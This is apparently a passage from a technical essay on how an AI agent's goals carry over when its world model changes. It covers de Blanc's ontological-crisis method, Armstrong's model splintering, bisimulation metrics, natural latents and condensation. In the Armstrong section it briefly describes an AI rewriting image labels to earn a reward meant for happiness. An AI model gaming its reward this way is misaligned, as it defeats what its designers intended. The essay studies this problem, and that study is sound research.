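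The method looks for the closest thing to an isomorphism by using a second map, from old states to new ones. This map is written φ<sup>−1</sup> in the paper, although it need not be a true inverse. Together the maps should make the models approximately bisimilar, meaning that each can approximately simulate the other. The agent can then predict an action's effect in the new model by converting its new state with φ, applying the old transition matrix, and converting the result back with φ<sup>−1</sup>. So φ<sup>−1</sup>*T*<sub>0</sub><sup>*x*</sup>φ should be close to *T*<sub>1</sub><sup>*x*</sup>. Sensor readings are the same in both models and need no converting back, so *A*<sub>0</sub>φ should be close to *A*<sub>1</sub>.

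Closeness here is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the measure of lost predictive accuracy that also determines which false hypothesis a Bayesian settles on. For a true distribution *P* and an approximation *Q* it is

$$D(P\,\|\,Q)=\sum_i P_i\ln\frac{P_i}{Q_i}.$$

For two matrices, the method adds up the divergences between corresponding columns. It then looks for the φ and φ<sup>−1</sup> that minimise

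$$\sum_x D(T_1^x\,\|\,\phi^{-1}T_0^x\phi)+D(A_1\,\|\,A_0\phi)+\sum_x D(T_0^x\,\|\,\phi T_1^x\phi^{-1})+D(A_0\,\|\,A_1\phi^{-1}).$$

The first two terms measure how badly the old model simulates the new one, and the last two how badly the new model simulates the old. (The paper prints the second term with φ<sup>−1</sup>*A*<sub>0</sub>φ and the fourth with φ*A*<sub>1</sub>φ<sup>−1</sup>. The dimensions of those matrices do not match, and the text around the formula makes clear that the versions given here are meant.)

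### Four cells become five

De Blanc searched for the two maps by hill-climbing, which starts with random values and keeps making small changes that improve the score until none do. The search can get stuck at a local optimum, a solution that is only better than its neighbours, and it found several. In the best result from ten runs, φ converts new cells into old ones with these probabilities:

| φ | New cell 1 | New cell 2 | New cell 3 | New cell 4 | New cell 5 |
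|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old cell 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Old cell 2 | 0 | 1 | 0.503 | 0 | 0 |
| Old cell 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.496 | 1 | 0 |
| Old cell 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The second map, φ<sup>−1</sup>, converts old cells into new ones:

| φ<sup>−1</sup> | Old cell 1 | Old cell 2 | Old cell 3 | Old cell 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New cell 1 | 1 | 0.014 | 0.001 | 0 |
| New cell 2 | 0 | 0.715 | 0 | 0 |
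| New cell 3 | 0 | 0.270 | 0.283 | 0 |
| New cell 4 | 0 | 0 | 0.715 | 0 |
| New cell 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

φ maps each end of the new corridor to the same end of the old one, and the cell next to each end to the corresponding old cell. It maps the new middle cell about half to the old second cell and half to the old third. If φ mapped the middle cell entirely to the old third cell, the old model would predict that a step to the right leads to the right end. That step actually leads to the new fourth cell, and the divergence is infinite when the model assigns zero probability to something certain to happen. By symmetry, φ cannot map the middle cell entirely to the old second cell either.

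The fit is far from perfect. Suppose the agent steps right from the new second cell, which is certain to take it to the new third. To predict this with the old model, it converts the new second cell to the old second cell, steps right to the old third, and converts back, which gives the new third cell a probability of only 0.283 and the new fourth 0.715. This column adds ln(1/0.283), or about 1.26, to the sum, which totals about 6.9. No pair of maps could reduce the sum to zero, because predictions that pass through four states cannot distinguish all five cells.

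The fit is still good enough for the agent's goal. Only the fifth cell maps to the old right end, so the new utilities are exactly (0, 0, 0, 0, 1), and the agent walks to the right end, as we would intuitively expect.

De Blanc also observes that converting a state to the other model and back almost recovers it. The printed matrices support this for the old cells. The old third cell comes back as itself with probability 0.855 and as the second cell with probability 0.142. (The paper prints 0.137 for the first cell where it should have 0.001, so that column adds up to more than 1.) But the new middle cell comes back as itself with probability only 0.276, as its left neighbour with probability 0.360 and as its right neighbour with probability 0.355. The old model has no middle cell, so the conversion loses the distinction between that cell and its neighbours.

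### A goal in the third cell

The right end is an easy goal to carry over, since the agent can see when it is there. With the same φ we can translate other goals that the paper does not consider:

| Goal in the old corridor | Old utilities | New utilities | Where the agent goes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stand at the right end | 0, 0, 0, 1 | 0, 0, 0, 0, 1 | Fifth cell |
| Stand in the third cell | 0, 0, 1, 0 | 0, 0, 0.496, 1, 0 | Fourth cell |
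| Stand in the second cell | 0, 1, 0, 0 | 0, 1, 0.503, 0, 0 | Second cell |
| Be as far right as possible | 0, 1, 2, 3 | 0, 1, 1.495, 2, 3 | Fifth cell |

An agent that wanted to stand in the third cell now goes to the fourth. In the old corridor, the third cell was both two steps from the left wall and one step from the right wall. In the new corridor, these are different cells. The method maps the old third cell to the one that is one step from the right wall, because its place in the structure is most similar. That would suit an agent that wanted to be near the right wall. If the agent had instead wanted to be two steps from a door in the left wall, it would now go to the wrong cell.

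The two agents have the same old utility function, and φ depends only on the models, so the method has to treat them alike, resolving the ambiguity without detecting it. A better search wouldn't help, because neither model contains information about why the agent wanted the third cell.

When each new state corresponds to exactly one old state, as when carbon splits into isotopes, averaging old utilities gives each new state the same value as the old one. Carbon-12 and carbon-14 would both be worth 10, and the agent would never consider the other solutions to the equation for the value of carbon. An average also cannot exceed its largest input, so no new state can be worth more than the best old one. In the last row of the table, an agent that gained one unit of utility for each step away from the left wall assigns 3 to the far end of the new corridor, although that is now four steps away.

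Structure can fail to determine φ even when the models are identical. Suppose an agent wants a coin in a sealed box to show heads, and can neither turn the coin nor see it. Both models have two states that never change and look the same. Matching heads with heads and matching heads with tails both give a sum of zero. The first requirement rules out using names to tell the states apart, so a hill-climbing search would end at one solution or the other depending on where it started. Facts usually leave more traces than this, but the translation of a goal about hidden facts is only as reliable as those traces.

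### Objections to the method

De Blanc intended the paper as an initial treatment of the subject and describes the method as ad hoc. It works only for finite state models in which the agent's sensors and motors stay the same, and it takes too much computation when those models are large. If the two models each have twenty yes-or-no features, each has about a million states, and φ alone would have about a trillion entries. The paper leaves open how to treat continuous models, models with time steps of different lengths, and larger models whose states have internal structure.

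Readers on the forum LessWrong were sceptical when they discussed the paper in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents’ Value Systems by Peter de Blanc*. One thought that choosing and upgrading an ontology involved so many hard philosophical problems that looking for specific algorithms was "doomed or at least highly premature". The example of the agent in the third cell partly supports this objection, because an algorithm can only settle what its inputs determine. But the corridor example also shows that an algorithm can be useful, because putting numbers on the ambiguity makes it much easier to see.

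Another reader asked why the paper used the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is not symmetric, and whether an agent that relied on it might behave erratically as it changed ontologies. The paper doesn't defend the choice. The sum as a whole is symmetric, though, because swapping the two models, along with φ and φ<sup>−1</sup>, only reorders its terms.

The translation is not reversible, even though the score is symmetrical. If the agent with the third-cell goal decided that the corridor had four cells again and translated its goal back, its utilities would be about (0, 0.13, 0.86, 0) instead of (0, 0, 1, 0). Further changes of model would blur the goal more. De Blanc's practical proposal avoids this because a programmer would write the utility function for one model and have it translated into every other model before the agent was switched on. An agent like Emmy has no complete list of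 models in advance, but it could keep its first model and utility function and translate from those each time.

Alternatively, the paper suggests using a single model that covers everything. The programmer would assign utilities to only some of its states, and the agent would have to generalise to the others. The agent would then be extending a goal from clear cases to unclear ones instead of translating it between models.

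### Model splintering

The alignment researcher Stuart Armstrong studies roughly this form of the problem, which he calls model splintering. *Technical model refinement formalism* defines a model broadly enough to cover both gas laws and corridors. A model *M* = (*F*, *E*, *Q*) consists of a set of features *F*, a set of environments *E* and a probability distribution *Q*. A feature is anything that might be true or have a value, such as the temperature in room 3 at 12:01. It can also have several values, like the frequency of white light, or none, like the height of white light. Each environment is a combination of feature values to which the model applies.

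A second model *M*\* = (*F*\*, *E*\*, *Q*\*) refines the first if there is a map *q* from some or all of its environments to the old ones, with at least one new environment for every old one. Its probabilities also have to be at least as good as the old ones when they are used to answer the old model's questions. For sets of old environments *E*<sub>1</sub> and *E*<sub>2</sub>, the new model's answer is

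$$Q^*_0(E_1\mid E_2)=Q^*\big(q^{-1}(E_1)\mid q^{-1}(E_2)\big),$$

where *q*<sup>−1</sup> collects all the new environments that correspond to a set of old ones. "At least as good" means some combination of accuracy and simplicity, which the formalism does not specify.

This is broader than refinement in the sense of splitting a category. It includes applying Newton's laws to the whole solar system after testing them on Earth, adding electromagnetism to those laws, and moving from the ideal gas law to the van der Waals equation, which allows for differences between gases.

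Let *R* be a reward function on the old environments. A refactoring of *R* is a reward function *R*\* on the new environments that agrees with *R* wherever *q* applies, so that *R*\*(*e*\*) = *R*(*q*(*e*\*)). A refactoring is natural if it also meets some standard of simplicity. If *R* has exactly one natural refactoring, it carries over to the new model; otherwise it splinters. A reward for an object's momentum carries over to any model in which momentum still makes sense. A reward for human smiles, intended as a reward for happiness, splinters in a model where people can smile without being happy.

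Armstrong gives a similar example in *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong* (2022), an interview on the AI research podcast AXRP. An AI is rewarded according to images of people. Images of smiling people have "happy" written on them, and the others have "sad". A reward for smiles and a reward for the word "happy" agree on all these images, but once the AI can change the text, it can earn the second reward, and not the first, by rewriting labels. Armstrong warns that goals will go "hideously wrong" if they keep their original naive definition while the model changes, and argues that they should change with the model.

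This account has an advantage over de Blanc's method because it treats ambiguity as a result in its own right. If an agent finds two natural refactorings that disagree, it has a reason to be cautious or to ask someone. In the corridor, one candidate for *q* counts cells from the left wall and another counts them from the right. Both match the old right end with the new one, but the old third cell corresponds to the new third cell under the first candidate and the new fourth under the second. In de Blanc's method, φ fixes this choice without showing the ambiguity.

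The account is less complete as a procedure. It takes *q* as given, while finding φ was the hardest part of the earlier method. It also relies heavily on the condition that reward functions be "natural". Without that condition, a single new environment outside the reach of *q* would splinter every reward function, since the reward there could be any number. For example, a reward for diamonds would agree with all past cases whether or not it counted the next diamond someone dug up. We would call the version that excludes that diamond unnatural, but the formalism contains no test for this. A theory of which concepts different models share, such as the theory of natural latents, might provide one.

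Later in the same series, *Underlying model of an imperfect morphism* (Armstrong, 2021) loosens the link between the models to a relation between their worlds, so a world in either model can correspond to several in the other. If the relation preserves both models' probabilities, a single underlying model lies behind them. *Generalised models* defines a "length" for relations that fit imperfectly, which measures how far the two sets of probabilities diverge. An agent could use this length to judge how well two models match, but a good match between probabilities does not determine what the agent should want in the third cell.

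### Matching states by what they are worth

Researchers in reinforcement learning have developed other ways to compare states in different models, usually in order to reuse what an agent has learned. They work with Markov decision processes, models in which the agent knows its current state and every state and action has a reward. For such models, Tao, Xu and You (2025), in *A Generalized Bisimulation Metric of State Similarity between Markov Decision Processes*, define the distance between a state *s* of one model and a state *s*′ of another as

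$$d(s,s')=\max_a\Big\{|R_1(s,a)-R_2(s',a)|+\gamma\,W\big(P_1(\cdot\mid s,a),\,P_2(\cdot\mid s',a);\,d\big)\Big\}.$$

Two states are close if every action *a* brings similar rewards now and leads to states that are also close. *W* is the Wasserstein distance, the smallest average distance, measured by *d*, that probability must move to turn one distribution into the other. The discount factor γ, a number below 1, gives later differences less weight. The definition refers to itself, but starting with all distances at zero and applying the formula repeatedly converges to a single solution.

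In the corridor every move has a certain result, so *W* is just the distance between the two cells the agent would enter. If the agent receives a reward of 1 for each step it spends at the right end, and γ is 0.9, we can work out which old cell is closest to each new one:

| New cell | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old cell according to de Blanc's φ | 1 | 2 | 2 or 3 | 3 | 4 |
| Closest old cell according to the metric | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |

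Except for the first cell, the metric matches cells that are the same number of steps from the reward. If the reward were at the left end, the metric would match cells by their distance from that end instead. Unlike φ, the metric therefore depends on the goal, which is what the agent with the door in the left wall needed.

Tao and colleagues prove that the distance between two states is at least the difference between the most reward an agent can expect from each. They also prove a limit on how much reward an agent can lose by treating each new state as an old one and following its old policy there. These guarantees can be loose. The right ends of the two corridors are about 2.5 apart because the metric also depends on actions that no sensible agent would take, even though an agent that stays at either end collects the same total of 10.

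Computing the metric requires the rewards in both models, but an agent that is still deciding what to want in its new model doesn't have the rewards for that model. It could use the metric to check a proposed translation, but not to produce one.

*Causally Abstracted Multi-armed Bandits* (Zennaro, Bishop and colleagues, 2024) proves that even an exact correspondence between models may not preserve the best choice. The paper studies an agent that repeatedly chooses among a few actions with uncertain rewards, and has both a detailed and a coarse causal model of its situation. The correspondence is exact if the agent gets the same probabilities whether it acts in the detailed model and then simplifies the result, or simplifies first and then acts. Even then, the obvious method of finding the best action in one model and taking the matching action in the other may not give the best action.

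This can go wrong in two ways. First, if the causal mechanism is symmetrical, the correspondence can swap the labels of both actions and outcomes and remain exact, as with heads and tails in the sealed box. Zennaro and colleagues think this unlikely in practice, and requiring the correspondence to preserve the ranking of outcomes rules it out. Second, even if the probabilities and the ranking of outcomes match, the best action can differ between the models because the rewards are spaced differently. Suppose one action always has a fair outcome, and another has a good outcome 40% of the time and a bad one otherwise. If bad, fair and good are worth 0, 0.5 and 1 in the first model, the safe action is better, by 0.5 to 0.4. If they are worth 0, 0.1 and 1 in the second, the risky action is better, by 0.4 to 0.1. An action's expected reward differs between the models by at most the error in the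 probabilities plus the error in the rewards, so a translation has to control both.

### Learning or deciding the new values

An agent that receives rewards from its environment can do without a translation. *When a Reinforcement Learning Agent Encounters Unknown Unknowns* (Zhu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) considers an agent that reaches a state it did not know existed, like a spacecraft leaving its home planet for the first time. The agent adds the state to its list, initially assumes that it is as valuable as the average known state, and then corrects this estimate from experience. Under certain assumptions, the average reward it loses per attempt by not knowing the best policy approaches zero as the number of attempts grows. One assumption is that unknown states are very probably worth no more than the average known state.

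This handles expansion, which neither averaging old utilities nor matching old states handles well. But the average is harmless only because later rewards replace it. A diamond-maker whose utility function covers only the old states would get no rewards to correct this first guess, so the new state would keep whatever value the rule assigned.

Such an agent could instead think about what it wants. *Learning the Value of Value Learning* (London and Mohseni, 2025) uses Jeffrey's theory to study an agent that splits one of its options into finer ones and considers how much it values each. In the paper's example, an arborist and a baker both want the same rare orange. They see only two possibilities, dividing it or fighting over it, until they realise that the arborist mainly wants the seeds and the baker the rind. Giving the seeds to the arborist and the rind to the baker is then better for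 both than division in general had seemed.

The agent does not know in advance how its values will turn out, but London and Mohseni require its present value for an option to equal the value it expects the option to have after reflection. If *q* is the probability that the agent will give the first part, given that it takes the option, and *u*<sub>1</sub> and *u*<sub>2</sub> are the values it will give the two parts, then

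$$U_0(A)=\mathbb{E}\big[q\,u_1+(1-q)\,u_2\big].$$

This is weaker than the equation that kept ordinary carbon at exactly 10. Reflection may raise or lower the value of carbon as a whole, provided the agent does not expect a change in a particular direction. A proof shows that, under fairly general conditions, an agent that is uncertain how its values will turn out should expect to gain from reflecting before it acts. It gains because once it can tell the parts of an option apart, it can choose the better part.

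The theorem gives the diamond-maker a reason to consider carbon-14 before it starts manufacturing isotopes. It does not determine what the agent should conclude, since reflection could lead to any of the three ways of valuing the isotopes. It also assumes that the new model still contains the old option, divided into finer ones. An agent that has replaced atoms with quantum fields must first work out what corresponds to carbon in its new model.

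## Which concepts survive a change of model

An agent that replaces a model built on atoms with one built on quantum fields can find carbon in the new model only if something there corresponds to it. The philosopher W. V. O. Quine popularised the idea that two models can make exactly the same testable predictions with completely different internal structures. Predictions alone therefore don't determine a model's concepts, which is a reason to doubt that the new model must contain anything corresponding to carbon.

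Suppose two postcards arrive every day, each with one word on it. Either both words are animals (cat or dog) or both are tools (hammer or saw), and all eight pairs are equally common. In Alice's model, the sender tosses a coin to choose a topic and then picks each word at random from that topic. In Bob's model, the sender picks the first word at random from all four and then picks the second at random from the two words of the same kind. Both models assign the same probability to every pair, but only Alice's contains a hidden variable for the topic.

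In practice, people share many concepts. Wentworth and Lorell (2025) point out in *Natural Latents* that babies can learn a new word from a handful of examples, so they must have singled out most of the likely meanings before hearing it. Wentworth and Lorell looked for conditions under which one agent, Alice, can be certain that another agent Bob's model determines one of her latent variables, even if she knows almost nothing about how his model works.

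### Mediators and redundant quantities

Let *X*<sub>1</sub> and *X*<sub>2</sub> be two parts of the world that both agents observe, such as the two words. A latent variable Λ mediates between them if they are independent given its value:

$$P(X_1,X_2\mid\Lambda)=P(X_1\mid\Lambda)\,P(X_2\mid\Lambda).$$

The topic is a mediator, which means it accounts for everything the two parts have in common. Someone who knows that today's topic is animals learns nothing more about the second word from seeing that the first is "cat".

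A variable Λ′ is redundant if it can be worked out from either part alone, so that Λ′ = *f*<sub>1</sub>(*X*<sub>1</sub>) = *f*<sub>2</sub>(*X*<sub>2</sub>) for some functions *f*<sub>1</sub> and *f*<sub>2</sub>. The topic is redundant too, because either postcard reveals it. The first word is not, because the second postcard doesn't reveal whether the first said "cat" or "dog". Wentworth and Lorell's example is the colour of a bicycle in a photograph, which a viewer can tell from any small patch.

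Their main theorem is that every mediator determines every redundant quantity. In an earlier post, *Natural Latents: The Math*, they compare the mediator to a pipe between the two parts. If the same information is present at both ends, it must have gone through the pipe.

There is also a short proof. Fix a value of Λ, and let *p* be the probability, given that value, that *f*<sub>1</sub>(*X*<sub>1</sub>) equals some particular number. Since *f*<sub>2</sub>(*X*<sub>2</sub>) always equals *f*<sub>1</sub>(*X*<sub>1</sub>), the probability that both equal that number is also *p*. But *X*<sub>1</sub> and *X*<sub>2</sub> are independent given Λ, so this probability is *p* × *p*. Then *p* = *p*², so *p* is 0 or 1. This holds for every number, so each value of Λ leaves exactly one possible value for Λ′.

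Few real quantities meet the two conditions exactly, so the theorem also has an approximate form, with errors in bits. The entropy *H* of a variable measures uncertainty about it, and a fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit. *H*(Λ′ | *X*<sub>1</sub>) is the uncertainty about Λ′ that remains, on average, for someone who knows *X*<sub>1</sub>. If at most ε<sub>red</sub> remains for someone who knows either part, and the true probabilities diverge from exact mediation by at most ε<sub>med</sub>, then

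$$H(\Lambda'\mid\Lambda)\le\varepsilon_{\text{med}}+2\,\varepsilon_{\text{red}} .$$

Suppose that Carol tosses a coin 1,000 times and notes whether heads or tails came up more often, then does the same with another 1,000 tosses. She starts out thinking every bias between 0 and 1 is equally likely. The bias mediates exactly between the two batches, because someone who knew it could learn nothing about one batch from the other. The majority in the first batch is almost redundant, because the first batch determines it and the second nearly always has the same majority unless the coin is close to fair.

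Wentworth and Lorell calculate that someone who has seen only the second batch has an average uncertainty of 0.058 bits about the first majority. A rough check gives nearly the same answer. A thousand tosses locate the bias to within about 0.03, so the majority is in real doubt only when the bias is between about 0.47 and 0.53. That range covers 6% of the possible biases, and the uncertainty there is about 1 bit, so the average is about 0.06 bits.

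With ε<sub>med</sub> = 0 and ε<sub>red</sub> = 0.058, the theorem implies that someone who knows the bias has at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about the majority. Counting the redundancy errors separately halves this bound, because the first batch determines its own majority without error. The actual uncertainty is about 0.041 bits. The theorem does not limit uncertainty about the bias given the majority, and someone who knows only that most flips in the first batch were heads still has little idea whether the bias is 0.6 or 0.9.

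### A guarantee of translation

Wentworth and Lorell use the term "natural latent" for a variable, such as the topic of the postcards, that is both a mediator and redundant. Suppose that Alice and Bob assign the same probabilities to *X*<sub>1</sub> and *X*<sub>2</sub>, and that each has a latent variable that mediates between *X*<sub>1</sub> and *X*<sub>2</sub>. Alice can be sure that her latent is a function of Bob's, whichever mediator he uses, if and only if hers is natural.

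One direction follows from the main theorem. Bob's latent is a mediator, so if Alice's latent is natural, and therefore redundant, his latent determines hers.

For the other direction, suppose that Alice has the guarantee. It must hold for every mediator Bob might use, including *X*<sub>1</sub> itself, which is a mediator because *X*<sub>1</sub> and *X*<sub>2</sub> are trivially independent given *X*<sub>1</sub>. Alice's latent must therefore be a function of *X*<sub>1</sub>. The same argument applies to *X*<sub>2</sub>, so her latent must be a function of *X*<sub>2</sub> too. This makes it redundant, and since it was already a mediator, it is natural.

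Bob made this choice with the postcards when he used the first word as his latent variable. Alice can work out the topic "animals" from the word "cat", but Bob can't recover the word from the topic. If both latents are natural, each determines the other, so Alice and Bob have the same concept under different names.

A natural latent contains the least information of any mediator and the most of any redundant variable. Wentworth and Lorell suggest that this gives different minds two reasons to converge on it. A system that can pass little information between its parts will tend to keep only what it needs for prediction, and a system that must still work after losing any one input will tend to rely on what it could learn from the others.

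The result also applies to a single agent if we treat Alice as the agent before it changes its model and Bob as the agent afterwards. If the old goal concerned a natural latent, the new latent determines the old latent's value, so the old utility function still applies. An agent that kept both models could calculate the translation. For each value of the new latent, it would use the new model to generate an example of *X*<sub>1</sub>, then apply *f*<sub>1</sub> to calculate the old latent. In the exact case, every example generated from the same new value gives the same old value. De Blanc's map from new states to old ones came from a search that could return different maps.

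### Where natural latents exist

Exact natural latents are rare. If every combination of values of *X*<sub>1</sub> and *X*<sub>2</sub> has some chance of occurring, then *f*<sub>1</sub>(*X*<sub>1</sub>) and *f*<sub>2</sub>(*X*<sub>2</sub>) are always equal only if both functions are the same constant. A constant contains no information, and it mediates between the parts only if they are already independent. The postcards have a natural latent because "cat" never arrives with "hammer". If the second word came from the wrong topic once in a thousand days, no exact natural latent would exist. The sender's topic would still be an approximate one, with a redundancy error of about 0.011 bits.

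Temperature is Wentworth and Lorell's standard example of an approximate natural latent. In a closed container of gas that has settled, measuring any chunk large enough to contain many molecules gives almost the same temperature. The molecules move chaotically, so the details of two well-separated chunks are nearly independent given the temperature. De Blanc's agent, which wants to keep a region at a certain temperature, might therefore be able to keep its goal when its designers give it a quantum model. This would require the old and new models to make the same predictions about two chunks of gas, and the new model's latents to explain everything the chunks have in common.

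A reader of the earlier post objected that the chunks may have more in common than their temperature. If one side of the room used to be colder, the present positions and speeds of the molecules still contain traces of that history, because the laws of physics are deterministic. An agent with unlimited computing power could find those traces, so temperature is a mediator only for agents that can't follow every molecule. No embedded agent can, but two agents with very different computing power might still disagree about which variables are natural.

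Things that last while everything around them gets scrambled are also good candidates. If someone removes a card from a deck and shuffles the rest thoroughly, the identity of the missing card is a natural latent between the order before the shuffle and the order after it. Either order reveals which card is missing, and the two have almost nothing else in common.

The total number of heads in Carol's 2,000 tosses gives a very good estimate of the coin's bias, but it is not a mediator, because the two batches are still dependent once the total is known. If the total was 1,200 and the first batch had 610 heads, the second must have had 590.

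Everyday categories fit the definition less well. The reader who raised the objection about gas also pointed out that children have more in common with one another than with adults, and that many other groups of people are similarly alike. A latent that made individual people independent of each other would have to include the details of all these groups, which is far more than people usually mean by "human".

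Another reader described three boxes of doughnuts. All three have the same proportion of large doughnuts, but only the first two have the same proportion of chocolate ones. If these proportions are unknown and unrelated, no natural latent covers all three boxes. To mediate between the first two boxes, the latent would have to include their proportion of chocolate doughnuts, but then nobody could work out the latent from the third box.

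### Condensation

Sam Eisenstat's theory of condensation, published in 2025, handles such cases by allowing several latents, each shared by a different group of observables. Demski (2025), in *Condensation*, explains it with an information desk. Visitors ask one or more questions from a known list, and a clerk fetches every notebook tagged with any of those questions. The only aim is to minimize the amount of text the clerk has to fetch. If the notebooks on fluid mechanics and population dynamics both included an introduction to differential equations, anyone who asked about both subjects would get it twice. If the introduction is in a separate notebook with both tags, the clerk fetches it only once.

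In the formal version, latent variables replace the notebooks and observables replace the questions. *Y<sub>S</sub>* is the latent that contributes to the observables in the set *S*, and the agent has to be able to reconstruct each observable from the latents that contribute to it. The score for a question about a set *Q* of observables is

$$\text{score}(Q)=\sum_{S\cap Q\neq\varnothing}H\big(Y_S\mid Y_T\text{ for all }T\supsetneq S\big)\;\ge\;H(X_Q).$$

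The sum covers every latent that contributes to anything in *Q*. Each term is a conditional entropy because the agent will also have read the latents that contribute to wider sets, and can use them to interpret the narrower one. The score cannot be lower than *H*(*X<sub>Q</sub>*), the information in the observables. A condensation is perfect if the score equals *H*(*X<sub>Q</sub>*) for every question.

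The postcards are a smaller version of an example that Kirchner (2026), in *Elementary condensation*, works out with three words. There are four bits to record, one for the topic and one for each choice within it. The number of bits an agent has to read depends on how it files them:

| | Word 1 | Words 1 and 2 | Words 2 and 3 | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Information in the words | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 |
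| Each word filed separately | 2 | 4 | 4 | 6 |
| Everything in one record | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Topic shared by words 2 and 3 only | 2 | 4 | 3 | 5 |
| Topic shared by all three words | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 |

Only the last arrangement is perfect. Under ordinary data compression, it and the single record would be equally good, because both take up four bits.

The score also favours models that describe data in terms of clusters. Suppose the observables are 36 points on a plane, in four clusters. The clusters form two groups, with those in the same group close together, and all four have the same shape, either round or stretched along one of the two diagonals. An agent could model the points as a sequence, predicting each from all the earlier ones. This is efficient for a question about all 36 points, but a question about only the last one requires everything used to predict the other 35. The agent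 could instead generate all the points together from one long list of random numbers, as some neural networks do, but then every question requires the whole list.

A better model has one variable for the shape, one for the centre of each group, one for the centre of each cluster and one for the remaining randomness in each point. A question about a single point now requires only four variables. For most questions, the score is much closer to the minimum, though it is not perfect because one point gives only a rough estimate of its cluster's centre.

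Eisenstat proved that two perfect condensations of the same observables must agree on each latent taken together with all the latents that contribute to wider sets. To see why the wider ones are necessary, suppose Alice records the choice within a topic as 0 for "cat" or "hammer" and 1 for "dog" or "saw", while Bob records 0 for "cat" or "saw" and 1 for "dog" or "hammer". Both condensations are perfect, but Alice's bit alone gives no information about Bob's. Given the topic, each bit determines the other.

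Natural latents are a special case of condensation. In a perfect condensation, an agent can work out each latent from any one of the observables that latent contributes to, which generalises redundancy. The wider latents explain whatever the narrower ones have in common, which generalises mediation. A natural latent over a set of observables becomes the one latent that contributes to all of them, and every other latent contributes to a single observable. If the natural latent is approximate, the error at most doubles, because the errors in mediation and redundancy add up. Eisenstat's theorem then implies the agreement between two natural latents. In the doughnut example, a condensation has a size latent that contributes to all three boxes and a flavour latent that contributes to the first two.

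Some data have no good condensation. Suppose two people each toss a fair coin, and a light comes on if the results match. Any two of these three observables are independent, so no informative latent can be worked out from more than one of them. The agent has to file all three separately and read 3 bits to answer a question about all of them, although any two determine the third. Demski warns that in some cases even an approximately perfect condensation is impossible. He also considers the theory a poor model of thought so far, because it ignores how much computation is needed and its rule for fetching notebooks seems artificial.

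When condensations are only nearly perfect, agreement may be looser. Eisenstat (2026), in *Research directions in condensation*, gives the example of a random walk, which moves up or down one step at a time. Alice might divide a 1,000-step walk at step 500, with the position there as her broadest latent, and then divide each half the same way. If Bob makes his first cut at step 480, his broadest latent leaves hers uncertain by four or five positions. Each of Alice's variables depends on a few of Bob's, with no one-to-one match. Eisenstat has a stronger result for latents whose sets of observables differ enough from each other, but would like less artificial examples of data it applies to.

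Kirchner calculated the score for features taken from small language models, including GPT-2. On the openings of children's stories, the best features came from a sparse autoencoder, a method that looks for rarely active features. But when the shared concept was which of 50 words had come first, an older statistical method did better, because the sparse autoencoder split the concept into yes-or-no features for individual words. Kirchner did not test the theorem's prediction that two sets of features with good scores agree with each other.

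### Evidence from neural networks

Researchers have looked for shared concepts more directly by comparing separately trained networks. Huh and colleagues supported the platonic representation hypothesis with 1,024 captioned images. Each item's ten nearest neighbours in an image model overlapped more with those in a language model when the language model was more capable. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, repeated the comparison with 204 pairs of models, correcting for the tendency of larger networks to look similar by chance. The correlation between capability and similarity fell from 0.86 to 0.45 on a measure of overall geometry, but stayed near 0.85 for neighbours. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) suggests the fall may come from how the correction treats the best-matching layers, which would leave overall convergence an open question.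 But Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, found that neighbours also match less in larger datasets. An image model and a language model shared 13.5% of their ten nearest neighbours among 1,024 items, but only 0.8% among 15 million. The models agreed on broad categories but organised the details within them differently, while models trained on the same kind of data continued to agree. According to *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026), language models also have similar representations before they make a decision (0.875 on a scale where 1 is identical) and much less similar ones afterwards (0.274). *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) describes the evidence for convergence as overwhelming, but acknowledges no consensus on what the networks converge to. So far, the evidence that models share broad categories is much stronger than the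 evidence that they share fine distinctions, and a goal may depend on either.

### Natural concepts and an agent's goals

For an agent with a goal, the most restrictive assumption is that the old and new models make the same predictions, since agents often change models because the old predictions were wrong. Wentworth and Lorell require the models to agree only about the two parts of the world being considered, so a scientist can check whether a concept is natural in the areas where the current theory works. If the concept is natural there, any later theory that makes the same predictions in those areas and explains what the two parts have in common will also determine the concept.

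The guarantee doesn't hold outside those areas. To an agent that believes Newton's physics, the time is a natural latent between two accurate clocks, since either clock reveals it and it explains why they agree. Relativity makes almost the same predictions for clocks at ordinary speeds, so the concept survives there. But the two theories disagree about a clock on a fast spaceship. In that case, an agent that wants happiness to last has to choose between two kinds of time, and the theorem gives no basis for choosing.

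The agents also have to agree on how to divide the world into observables. Demski points out that dividing observations into variables already imposes a conceptual frame. When Kirchner used the positions of words in random passages from the web as observables, none of the methods found concepts worth sharing between positions. The passages may still have shared concepts that this division did not reveal. A reader commenting on *Natural Latents: The Math* suggested starting from regions of space and time, because an embedded agent's sensors are in particular places. This seems reasonable for a gas, but it is less clear how to apply it to a goal about friendship.

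Even with agreement on both points, nobody knows which environments contain many natural latents. A concept can also survive a change of model without settling what the agent should want. Chemical tests on the same atom all show that it is carbon, and repeated weighings all show that it is carbon-14, so both concepts could be approximately natural. If the diamond-maker's old utility function gave 10 to every carbon atom, the agent can still apply it and give 10 to carbon-14. The theorem doesn't determine whether the agent should start to care about the difference between carbon-14 and other carbon.

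What an agent values also may not be natural. A redundant quantity leaves traces in more than one place, but people care about some things that leave hardly any, such as a pain that nobody else notices and the sufferer soon forgets. Many human goals concern latent variables in people's own models, which creates what alignment researchers call the pointers problem, and those variables need not be mediators or redundant. If a valued latent is not redundant, at least one of *X*<sub>1</sub> and *X*<sub>2</sub> does not determine it. A model that uses that observable as its latent will make all the same predictions without preserving what the agent valued, so whether the goal survives depends on which model the agent adopts.

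## Finding what a goal refers to inside a learned model

A concept can survive a change of model and still be hard to find. De Blanc's method starts from a list of each model's states, and the natural latents theorem concerns variables that someone has already chosen. When a computer learns a model from data, nobody writes such a list. Designers with a goal about diamonds and a program that predicts well still have to work out which part of the program, if any, represents diamonds.

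### Programs that nobody can read

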